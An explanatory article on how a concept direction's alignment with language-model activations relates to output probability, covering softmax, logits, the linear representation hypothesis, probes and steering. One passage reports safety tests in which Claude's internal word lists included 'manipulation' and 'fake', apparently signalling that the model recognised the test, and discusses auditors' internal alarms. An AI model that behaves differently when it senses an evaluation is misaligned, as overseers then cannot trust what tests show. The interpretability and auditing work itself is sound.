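# Does a concept direction's alignment with activations predict output probability?

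## Activations, concept directions and output probabilities

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To compute these probabilities, it first produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what information these activations carry. They often compare an activation with a concept direction, a list of the same length that they take to represent a concept such as France, the past tense or deceit. If the activation points closely along the direction, they conclude that the concept is present in the model's internal state. Whether this alignment also predicts a high probability for words for that concept depends on how the model turns activations into probabilities, and on what "predicts" means.

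### From a prompt to a probability

Before a language model processes the prompt "The capital of France is", a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words, fragments and punctuation marks. Each of the five words here is typically one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers whose length depends on the model. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming directions inside networks, gives the dimensions of two much-studied models. OpenAI's small GPT-2 has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

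The five vectors pass through the layers side by side, one for each token position. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, always from earlier to later ones, and this is how the vector at "is" comes to contain anything about "capital" and "France". The other part, a small network known as an MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the rule for layer $\ell$ as

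$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. In Llama-3.1-8B the vector that leaves the last layer is therefore the starting vector plus 64 additions. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and an activation, in the sense that matters here, is its state at one layer and one token position.

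The short prompt thus produces 160 activations in Llama-3.1-8B, five for each of 32 layers. Only one of them, the last layer's activation at "is", goes directly into the prediction of the next token. The other 159 matter through what they pass on. A researcher can measure a concept at any of them, so the place of measurement may be far from the place where the output forms. Yu (2023) uses this very prompt to trace where the answer "Paris" comes from: at the bottom of the stack the vector corresponds to only a small probability for "Paris", which the later additions make large. (Turning an unfinished activation into token probabilities is the trick known as the logit lens, from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020).)

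After the last layer, a normalisation rescales the activation to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a constant that the model learned in training. The output matrix then converts the result, $\tilde h$, into one score per token, called a logit. Each row of the matrix is one token's unembedding vector. The logit of token $t$ is the inner product of its row $u_t$ with $\tilde h$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 525 million in all. Recent vocabularies are larger. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 248,320 rows for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, whose vectors have only 2,560 numbers.

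Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) sets out formally:

$$z_t = u_t \cdot \tilde h, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Paris", 3 for "Lyon" and 2 for "the". Their exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4. Dividing each by their sum, 175.9, gives probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. In a real model, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the probability of "Paris" depends on every token's logit.

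The model assigns probabilities to individual tokens, but a concept can correspond to many tokens. "Paris" may have separate vocabulary entries with and without a leading space or a capital letter, and the concept of French text covers thousands of entries. A concept's output probability is therefore the sum of the probabilities of the tokens that a researcher decides express it. Names that span several tokens are harder to measure because the next-token probability covers only the first token of the name.

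### Measuring alignment

A concept direction is a vector that researchers have some reason to link to a concept. It has as many entries as the activation. Researchers obtain such vectors by comparing average activations, training a classifier, or taking them from the output matrix. Alignment is how closely the activation points along the vector, and researchers usually measure it in one of two ways.

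The inner product of an activation $h$ and a direction $c$ is $h \cdot c = h_1c_1 + h_2c_2 + \dots$, the same operation that produces a logit. Cosine similarity divides it by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(h, c) = \frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}.$$

It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

The inner product and the cosine can rank concept directions differently. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, the direction for France is (1, 0), and the direction for Paris is (0, 0.5). The inner product with the activation is 3 for France and 2 for Paris, so France ranks higher, but the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 for France and 2/(5 × 0.5) = 0.8 for Paris, which reverses the order. The Paris vector is closer in direction to the activation but half as long as the France vector, and the inner product depends on length. Doubling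 the activation to (6, 8) doubles both inner products and leaves both cosines unchanged.

Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 1/64, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is about six times that typical value, even though two vectors drawn at that angle on paper would look almost perpendicular.

### Why researchers think concepts are directions

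This arithmetic is useful only if concepts correspond to directions, a claim known as the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Barez and colleagues give, the inner product of an activation with a concept's direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction changes the model's behaviour to match. The strong form of the hypothesis is that all concepts work this way, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, while the weak form is only that some do. Even in the strong form, the inner product is an approximate measure. If a model stores more concepts than its vectors have entries, as many researchers believe, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so a measurement along one includes small contributions from other concepts.

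*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2013 finding that the step from the word vector for "queen" to the one for "king" was about the same as the step from "woman" to "man". Even then the result depended on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies on one benchmark but under 30% on a broader one. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became much more common after 2022, and by December 2025 the survey had counted 612 papers that used it.

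Some evidence suggests that models represent concepts as linear directions in their activations, but there are counterexamples. In a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello, a linear classifier reading the activations did poorly at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece (62–75% accuracy). When researchers instead classified pieces as "mine" or "yours", accuracy reached 99% by the fourth of seven layers, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge made the generated text more about the bridge. However, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture, and numbers can lie on a spiral. Results also vary between similar relations. In two models, researchers found a linear map from countries to their capitals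 but none from companies to their chief executives, apparently because the latter pairs occur together less often in the training text.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model of next-token prediction to explain why training produces concept directions. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the next token could be "king" or "queen", because the context leaves gender open. The odds between the two depend on the activation only through its inner product with the difference of their unembedding vectors. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the model has learned the same odds for "man" against "woman" as for "king" against "queen". Then the two unembedding differences have the same inner product with each of those activations, so they must be parallel, at least within the part of the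 space that the activations span. A second theorem drops this strong assumption about equal odds. It shows that with the activations held fixed and a simplified training loss, gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that trains these networks) drives the cosine between such differences towards 1.

That argument concerns the last layer, where the model multiplies activations by the output matrix, but experimenters mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. They also object that the weak form is close to unfalsifiable, because anyone can dismiss a counterexample by saying it isn't one of the "some" concepts the hypothesis covers. They propose stating each claim for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that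 the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can also shift between layers and between languages. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law, which seems about right.

### Three meanings of "predict"

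The sentence "alignment predicts probability" can express three different claims, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

*Ranking* compares concepts within a single context. At the word "is" in the example prompt, a researcher scores the activation against directions for Paris, France, Europe and rivers. The ranking claim is that the concept with the highest score also has the highest output probability. Researchers rely on this claim when they treat the top-scoring concept as what the model is about to write. The claim requires scores that are comparable between concepts, and the France and Paris example above shows that this is not guaranteed.

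Testing for *correlation* means fixing the concept, varying the context over thousands of prompts, and checking whether words for France tend to be more probable where the activation aligns more with the France direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the usual expectation that the activation's inner product with a concept's direction rises steadily with the presence of the property in the input. This doesn't establish the claim about outputs, because a passage can be entirely about France while the most likely next word is "the". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, come closer with what they call the measurement sense of linearity, in which the log-odds that the output is, say, French rather than English are a linear function of the activation.

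*Intervention* keeps the concept and context fixed and changes the activation. In steering, a researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha c$ while the model runs. If $c$ has length 1, this raises the activation's inner product with $c$ by exactly $\alpha$ at that point. The claim is that the concept's output probability also rises. Park and colleagues define a matching sense of linearity here too, with the stricter requirement that steering should change the target concept without changing unrelated ones.

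One of the three claims can be true while another is false. A concept may rank first in two contexts and yet be less probable in the one where its score is higher, because the scores of other concepts have risen even more. Pushing the activation along a concept's direction may raise the concept's probability a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent, and still leave it far less probable than the top token. The riskiest step is inferring the effect of an intervention from a correlation, because a correlation does not establish cause. Lee and colleagues say a representation has formed if a linear classifier can recover the concept from the activation, and is used if the rest of the network relies on it to produce the output. A classifier alone therefore cannot show that the network uses the representation.

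These distinctions matter most to people who use alignment scores to infer what a model is "thinking". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) takes a similar approach, scoring activations against one direction per vocabulary token and listing the top words. In safety tests of Claude models, the lists included "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even when the output did not spell these out. They sometimes also included "fake" and "fictional", which the paper interprets as a sign that the model recognised the test. What an auditor may conclude from "panic" at the top of a list depends on which claim holds. Expecting the word to appear in the next few tokens relies on the ranking claim. An alarm that goes off whenever the score crosses a threshold relies on the correlation claim holding across contexts, including some its designers may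 never have tried. Subtracting the direction to calm the model relies on the intervention claim.

An alignment score that only reproduced next-token probabilities would be redundant, because anyone with access to a model's logits can compute those probabilities directly. Auditors care about concepts that shape the computation without appearing in the text. In those cases alignment is high and output probability is low, but a badly chosen direction produces the same pattern.

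## How alignment becomes probability at the last layer

After the final normalisation, a language model computes its output probabilities with one matrix multiplication and a softmax. The final activation's alignment with a token's unembedding vector is therefore exactly related to the token's probability. Because this relation follows from how the output is computed, Lee and colleagues warn against using it to justify claims about earlier layers.

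### The log-odds identity

The softmax divides each $e^{z_i}$, with $z_i = u_i \cdot \tilde h$, by the same sum, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still gives this as the standard output layer. Dividing the probability of token $i$ by that of token $j$ cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = z_i - z_j = (u_i - u_j)\cdot\tilde h.$$

This equality holds for every pair of tokens in every context. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable. The token with the larger inner product is therefore always more probable. So the ranking claim is true at the last layer, provided that the concept directions are unembedding vectors and the measure of alignment is the inner product.

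For a token's probability on its own, the guarantee is weaker. The logarithm of the softmax is

$$\log P(i) = u_i\cdot\tilde h - \log\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot\tilde h}.$$

The second term is the same for all tokens in one context, so it cancels in a comparison between two tokens. But it differs between contexts, so a higher inner product in one prompt than in another does not guarantee a higher probability.

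Cosine similarity loses even the ranking. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, write the logit as a product of two lengths and a cosine, $z_i = \lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert\tilde h\rVert\cos\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. Within one context all tokens share the activation's length, but each has its own $\lVert u_i\rVert$. If both cosines are positive, token $i$ beats token $j$ exactly when

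$$\frac{\lVert u_i\rVert}{\lVert u_j\rVert} > \frac{\cos\theta_j}{\cos\theta_i}.$$

A long unembedding vector can thus produce a high logit even when it is poorly aligned with the activation. Demeter and colleagues report that in neural language models the lengths vary widely while the angles fall into a narrow range, so length dominates the logits. They give no figures for this, and their experiments used small models from before transformers became standard.

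### A perfectly aligned token that loses

Suppose that activations have only two entries, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the normalised final activation is (4, 3), which has length 5.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Cosine | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 5 | 4.7% |
| B | (2, 0) | 0.8 | 8 | 94.6% |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6% |

The activation points exactly along A's vector, so A has a cosine of 1, the highest possible. B's vector is about 37 degrees off, which gives it a cosine of 0.8, but it is twice as long as A's, which more than makes up for the lower cosine. B's logit is 3 higher than A's, so B is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable.

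Suppose a fourth token, D, has the vector (2, 0.1). Its logit is 8.3, slightly above B's. Adding D gives it 56% of the probability and lowers B's share from 94.6% to about 42%, although B's vector and the activation haven't changed. B is still 20 times as likely as A. A real model's vocabulary stays fixed, but a token's probability falls in the same way whenever a competitor's logit is higher in one context than in another.

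The length of the activation also affects the probabilities. If the activation in the three-token example shrinks to (0.8, 0.6), a fifth of its former length, every cosine stays the same, but the logits shrink to 1, 1.6 and 0.6. The probabilities become about 29% for A, 52% for B and 19% for C, so the order is the same but B's lead is much smaller. In general, multiplying the activation by a positive number $s$ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $s$. Here, B's odds over A fall from about 20 to $20^{0.2}$, or about 1.8.

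The two activations also provide a counterexample to the correlation claim. From the short activation to the long one, A's inner product rises from 1 to 5 and its cosine stays at 1, but its probability falls from 29% to 4.7%. Slightly lengthening the activation raises a token's probability only if the token's logit is above the probability-weighted average of all logits. At (4, 3) that average is about 7.8 and A's logit is 5, so any further lengthening lowers A's probability even though it raises A's logit.

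A single token's score is also unreliable because adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix can change it without changing any probability. Such a shift changes all logits by the same amount, which has no effect on the softmax output. For example, with the activation at (4, 3), adding (0, −2) to the vectors of A, B and C lowers each logit by 6 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but A's cosine falls from 1 to −0.12. Jiang and colleagues point out that predicting tokens requires only the differences between logits, and that training leaves the ordinary inner product between representations unidentified, which is one motive for the alternative inner products that some researchers use. The shift does not affect the difference between two token vectors, $u_i - u_j$, and the inner product of the activation with this difference is the log-odds of token $i$ against token $j$.

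### What the final normalisation leaves of length

The toy activation could have any length, but a real one cannot. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, work out the geometry for RMSNorm, the kind of normalisation that Llama models use:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}},$$

where $x$ is the raw activation and $d$ its number of entries. The output has length $\sqrt d$, which for Llama-3.1-8B is 64. Shrinking the raw activation to a fifth shrinks the numerator and the denominator together and leaves the result unchanged. (The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. It makes the output very slightly too short, an effect that fades in larger models.) Simple rescaling of the raw activation, then, does nothing to the probabilities.

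The learned constants that follow, usually called gains, stretch the sphere of possible activations into an ellipsoid. With gains of 3 and 1 on two entries, an activation along the first entry becomes three times as long as one along the second. An activation's direction therefore determines its length.

A researcher can tidy this up by moving the gains into the output matrix, as Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, do. Multiplying the entries of every $u_i$ by the gains gives new vectors $u'_i$ and the same logits, and the activation keeps its fixed length. For a model with RMSNorm and no added constants,

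$$z_i = \sqrt d\,\lVert u'_i\rVert\cos(x, u'_i).$$

For a given token, everything on the right-hand side except the cosine is constant, so the token's logit rises and falls with its cosine across contexts. Within a single context, a token with a higher cosine can still have a lower logit than another token, because the vectors $u'_i$ have different lengths. The exact relation also holds only for the adjusted vectors, not for the cosine between the raw activation and an original row of the output matrix.

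Even with a fixed length, a model can make all its logits smaller at once. Suppose the toy activation has a third entry, every unembedding vector has a zero there, and normalisation fixes the length at 5. While the third entry is zero, the output matrix receives (4, 3, 0). If the last layer writes 24.5 into the third entry, the raw length rises to 25, and normalisation divides everything by five. The output matrix now receives (0.8, 0.6, 4.9), and the probabilities are 29%, 52% and 19%, the same as for the shrunken activation. This time the cosines change too, because the vector has turned. A's cosine falls from 1 to 0.2, and the others fall in proportion.

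Stolfo and colleagues found that real models contain neurons (single units in the MLP) that work this way. They call them entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The output matrix of GPT-2 Small can be decomposed into 768 perpendicular directions. It shrinks activations along about a dozen of these almost to zero, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those. To test whether the neurons act through the normalisation, the researchers fixed each neuron they tested at its average value over 25,600 tokens of text, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding its scale constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it made the effect on the model's prediction error much smaller, in some cases a small fraction of the original.

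In another test, the researchers gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which the model can continue with near certainty. Holding one entropy neuron at its average value from the first pass cut the entropy on the second pass by up to 70%. That neuron normally keeps the probabilities much less extreme, while hardly affecting which token ranks highest. They found entropy neurons in five model families, up to 7 billion parameters. They also found neurons that shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text, so a word's probability can change because the word is common or rare, even if its concept is just as relevant as before.

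Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later confirmed the mechanism in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing normalisation. They replaced every normalisation in the GPT-2 models with a fixed scaling and retrained briefly. In the resulting GPT-2 Medium, disabling the three strongest confidence neurons no longer had any effect, and average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, a sign of overconfidence. They suspect that the neurons' loss of function explains only part of this.

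They also measured the error that comes from ignoring the normalisation. Direct logit attribution, a common technique, takes the inner product of one component's contribution to the activation with an unembedding vector and treats the scale as constant. For the attention heads of the original GPT-2 Small, this estimate was off by 49% of the average true effect. In the version of the model without normalisation, the error was zero.

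### Tokens that can never come first

Token A in the toy vocabulary has a worse handicap than its short vector. Its vector is a blend of the other two, $u_A = 0.4\,u_B + 0.6\,u_C$, and the inner product preserves blends, so for every possible activation

$$z_A = 0.4\,z_B + 0.6\,z_C.$$

A's logit is an average of B's and C's, so it can at best tie with them, and no activation makes A the single most likely output. A's probability peaks at about 34%, when C's is 40%.

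Demeter and colleagues proved this in general. If a token's unembedding vector lies inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape that contains them all), some token on the hull always has at least as high a probability. They called this effect "stolen probability" and looked for it in two kinds of recurrent language model, with vectors of 50, 100 and 200 numbers. For the weaker model with 50-number vectors, they found the highest probability each word reached on the training text. The top 500 words inside the hull averaged 0.004%, while the top 500 other words averaged 44.3%. A simple model that counts three-word sequences gave the interior words an average peak of 20.7%, so the text itself did not make them unpredictable.

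The effect weakened as the vectors gained dimensions. In the stronger model, the average peak probability of the interior words rose from 0.4% with 50 dimensions to 40% with 200. The method for finding interior words was also approximate, so it was unclear whether the effect mattered for models in practical use.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, used an exact test to determine whether a model has tokens that can never rank first. Token $t$ can rank first if some activation satisfies $(u_i - u_t)\cdot\tilde h < 0$ for every other token $i$. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, either finds such an activation or proves that none exists. In the seven language models they tested, including BERT and GPT-2, every token could rank first. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could not,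 nearly all of them stray characters and other tokenisation artefacts. All 13 came from one collection of models whose vectors have 512 numbers. These models also add a fixed bias to each token's logit. Because the biases do not shrink with the activation, the activation's length can affect even the ranking.

To save time, they first ran a quick search for an activation that ranks a given token first. The search starts from an activation equal to the token's own unembedding vector. If another token scores higher there, the search reflects the activation across the boundary where the two tie and tries again. For the language models, this took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average, so an activation that points exactly along a token's vector usually ranks that token first in those models, and A is the exception. However, these activations were constructed, and prompts may not produce anything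 like them.

Later work has largely removed the worry that some tokens can never win. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports the same test on two more transformer models, and again no token was found that cannot win. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that vectors with as few as two numbers can, in principle, give the right top token its right probability in every context, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For example, if the unembedding vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, an activation pointing at any one of them makes that token the winner. The only reason A cannot win is that its vector lies on the line between B and C.

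An activation of 4,096 numbers cannot set 128,256 logits independently, so it cannot produce every possible ranking of the tokens. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with seven tokens and random vectors of three numbers, in which only 352 of the 5,040 conceivable rankings can occur. At realistic sizes, almost any token can rank first, but almost none of the conceivable full rankings can occur, and the set of those that can is distinctive enough to identify the model. Alignment with a concept direction therefore never affects one token in isolation. When an activation turns towards one unembedding vector, other logits change too, in a pattern that the output matrix fixes. The paper adds that even a ranking the matrix allows may never appear, because the earlier layers may never produce the activation it requires.

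Researchers often call this limit the "softmax bottleneck", a term from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), which proved that if the vectors have too few dimensions for the complexity of the language, a model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. The bottleneck depends on the number of dimensions, whereas stolen probability depends on how the vectors are arranged within them. The bottleneck also looks milder now than it once did. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens.

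A model can still fail to learn a pattern that its output matrix can express. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer on an artificial language in which each sequence repeats a single symbol. It learned the pattern easily with 1,024 symbols but failed with 131,072 at every learning rate they tried, even though suitable weights provably exist. They trace the failure to the output layer, which in standard language models blocks 95–99% of the training signal, measured by the length of the gradient vector, from reaching the layers below.

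### Concepts that many tokens express

So far each concept has had one token, but usually a concept has several, and a researcher has to add up their probabilities. Suppose that after the prompt "She wrote the letter on her", only three tokens matter: "phone" with a logit of 3, "computer" with 2.8 and "PC" with 2.5. Their probabilities are 41%, 34% and 25%. "Phone" is the most likely token, but a computer is the most likely concept because "computer" and "PC" total 59%. Ranking tokens by inner product therefore gives the wrong order of concepts, even though it orders the tokens correctly.

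*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem for multiple-choice tests, where "computer" and "PC" compete for probability although both would be right. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition is harmless if the total probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two, because regrouping synonyms then can't change which answer wins. If the listed answers here are "phone" and "computer", the condition fails, because "PC" alone has 25% and the gap is about 7 percentage points.

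Adding D, the fourth toy token, lowered B's probability from 94.6% to 42%. But if D is a synonym of B, the probability of their shared concept rose to 97.7%, the total for B and D.

Summing also changes the mathematics. For a concept with token set $S$ and a rival with token set $T$, the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{P(S)}{P(T)} = \log\sum_{i\in S}e^{u_i\cdot\tilde h} - \log\sum_{j\in T}e^{u_j\cdot\tilde h}.$$

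When each set contains one token, this equation reduces to the earlier identity. With more tokens, generally no fixed direction has an inner product with the activation equal to the right-hand side. The average of the tokens' unembedding vectors fails because it measures the average logit, while a sum of exponentials depends mostly on the largest logit. For example, two synonyms with logits of 5 and 5 have the same average as two with logits of 9 and 1, but the exponentials of the second pair sum to 27 times as much. Near any given activation, the best direction is the average of the unembedding vectors weighted by each token's share of the concept's probability. This direction changes as the most likely word changes from "PC" to "computer".

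One exception, which covers the textbook examples, is when the two sets pair up, as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", and every pair differs by the same vector $c$. The first sum is then $e^{c\cdot\tilde h}$ times the second, so the log-odds of the whole concept are exactly $c\cdot\tilde h$. This is the cleanest case in which alignment with a single concept direction gives a concept's output odds. The theorem of Jiang and colleagues partly supports the equal-difference condition, since it shows that gradient descent makes such differences point the same way, but not that it makes them equally long.

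The size of a model's vectors doesn't much limit its ability to spread probability over synonyms. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that an output layer can come arbitrarily close to splitting probability evenly over every set of $k$ tokens if and only if the vectors have at least $2k$ dimensions. So 4,096 dimensions are enough for any set of up to 2,048 tokens, assuming the model can tune its activations finely enough.

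Deciding which tokens to count is harder. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) trains models to raise the summed probability of a word and its synonyms in context. For "this sticker can be placed", the set includes "attached", "put" and "installed". None of those would belong in a sentence about a runner who placed third. *Conceptizer* (2026) uses concepts with fixed word lists. A token counts towards a concept if it is a listed word or the first token of one. One token can therefore belong to several concepts, and tokens that match no list go to a separate "no concept" outcome. A researcher who adds up these concept probabilities must decide how to divide the probability of shared tokens, or the total can exceed 100%.

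Scoring a concept by its first token can overstate its probability. If "New" counts towards New York, the score also includes the probability of New Zealand and of "New" as an ordinary adjective. The alternative is to score whole phrases, as *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) does. It multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens, groups phrases with the same meaning, and separately tracks the probability that falls outside all groups. If "New" has a probability of 30% and "York" after "New" has 50%, the phrase has a probability of 15%. But the 50% comes from a different activation, which the model computes only after "New" has been added to the text. So although the log-odds identity holds exactly at both positions, alignment at the first does not determine the probability of the full name.

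## Choosing a concept direction and a measure of alignment

At the last layer, the output matrix contains a direction for every token. For earlier layers, and for concepts that no single word expresses, researchers have to construct a direction. Different methods can produce quite different vectors for the same concept, and a high alignment score means something different for each.

### Four vectors for Paris

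The most direct method is to subtract one row of the output matrix from another, for example $u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{London}}$. The inner product of this difference with the normalised final activation is the log-odds of "Paris" against "London", by the log-odds identity. For a broader concept such as gender, Park and colleagues average the differences of many word pairs, such as "king" and "queen". They tested 27 concepts in Meta's LLaMA-2 7B by comparing each pair's difference with the average of the others. For 26 of the concepts, these differences aligned with the average much more closely than differences between random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts.

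A linear probe starts from labelled examples instead. A researcher collects activations from texts that are about Paris and texts that are not, then fits a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{about Paris}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the labels as well as possible. The weights $w$ are the concept direction. This probability is the classifier's estimate of what the text is about, which is separate from the model's probability for the token "Paris". A high score means that the activation resembles the positive examples in whatever way best separated them from the negative ones, and that may not be the concept itself. Park and colleagues give the example of training data in which French texts are more often about men. A probe for French could then pick up on gender too, whereas a difference of unembedding vectors would not.

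A difference of means needs no classifier. With $n$ pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, it is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) built such vectors for behaviours like refusal and sycophancy. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, so most unrelated content cancels. When pairs are less closely matched, $v$ also includes everything else that differs on average. For example, if the Paris texts mention art more often, part of the "Paris" direction represents art.

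A probe and a difference of means can give different directions even on the same data. Suppose the average activations of the two groups differ by (2, 2), and within each group the first entry has variance 1 and the second has variance 4. If the data are normally distributed and the entries vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each entry of the difference by its variance, because a noisier entry is less useful for telling the groups apart. This gives the direction (2, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the difference of means.

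Sparse autoencoders do without labels altogether. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of vectors, using only a few of them at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i x_i d_i, \qquad x_i = \max(0,\; e_i\cdot h + \beta_i).$$

Each dictionary vector $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises using many features at once, which favours vectors for patterns that recur across many texts. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at texts that activate them. A feature need not match a concept that anyone was looking for. Lee and colleagues cite an early example, a feature for words beginning with "w". The proper score is $x_i$, which depends on the separate reading vector $e_i$, rather than the inner product of the activation with $d_i$. That inner product can be high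 just because another active feature has a similar direction.

To compare the four, take a text that ends "Millions of tourists visit Paris every year. The most popular museum in Paris". The next word is almost certainly "is". At the final "Paris", one would expect roughly these results:

| Direction | What a high score supports | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding difference, Paris minus London | "Paris" is more likely than "London" as the next token | Probably positive |
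| Probe weights | The text resembles the labelled Paris texts | High |
| Difference of means | The activation is shifted the way Paris texts usually are | High |
| Autoencoder feature | A recurring pattern that researchers have named "Paris" is present | High, if such a feature exists |

All four scores can be high and correct while "Paris" has almost no chance of coming next. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 80%, "Paris" 0.01% and "London" 0.0001%. The log-odds of "Paris" against "London" are 4.6, since it is a hundred times as likely, but against "is" they are about −9. The unembedding difference shows what would come next if the choice were between two given words. The other three directions show that the text is about Paris, which is a fact about the input. (Lens methods offer a further kind of direction, one per vocabulary token at each layer.)

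### Measuring with one vector and pushing with another

Probe weights and differences of means have the same number of entries, so researchers often compare them by cosine similarity or use one in place of the other. Yao and colleagues object that the two are different kinds of thing. A difference of means is a displacement from one activation to another, while probe weights are a readout, which turns an activation into a number.

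The cosine between a probe and a displacement is meaningful only relative to a choice of coordinates. Suppose someone rewrites a model so that the first entry of every activation is ten times as large, and adjusts the other weights to keep the outputs the same. The displacement (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), and the probe (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same scores. Their inner product stays 2, but their cosine falls from 1 to about 0.2. A probe that detects a concept well may also be a poor direction to steer along.

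Park and colleagues make a similar distinction at the last layer. Directions in output space come from differences between unembedding vectors, while those in context space come from differences between final activations for pairs of prompts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two prompts must give different odds for the target concept but the same odds for concepts that can vary independently of it.

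"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proves that the output-space direction is the one to measure with. Measuring an activation along it gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king" up to a constant factor, which can differ for another pair, such as "roi" and "reine". The context-space direction is the one to add to the activation, because it raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of French over English.

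In a toy model with two-dimensional activations, let the output-space direction be (2, 1) for gender and (2, −1) for language. Adding (2, 1) to the activation raises the log-odds for gender by 5, the inner product of (2, 1) with itself. But it also raises the log-odds for language by 3, so French words become more likely as well as female ones. Adding (0.5, 1) instead raises the log-odds for gender by 2 and leaves the log-odds for language unchanged.

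To get from one kind of direction to the other, Park and colleagues use what they call a causal inner product. They define it as any inner product under which "causally separable" concepts, meaning concepts that can vary freely of each other, are at right angles. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because one word can't make both changes. Their formula is

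$$\langle c, c'\rangle_C = c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c', \qquad a = \Sigma^{-1}c,$$

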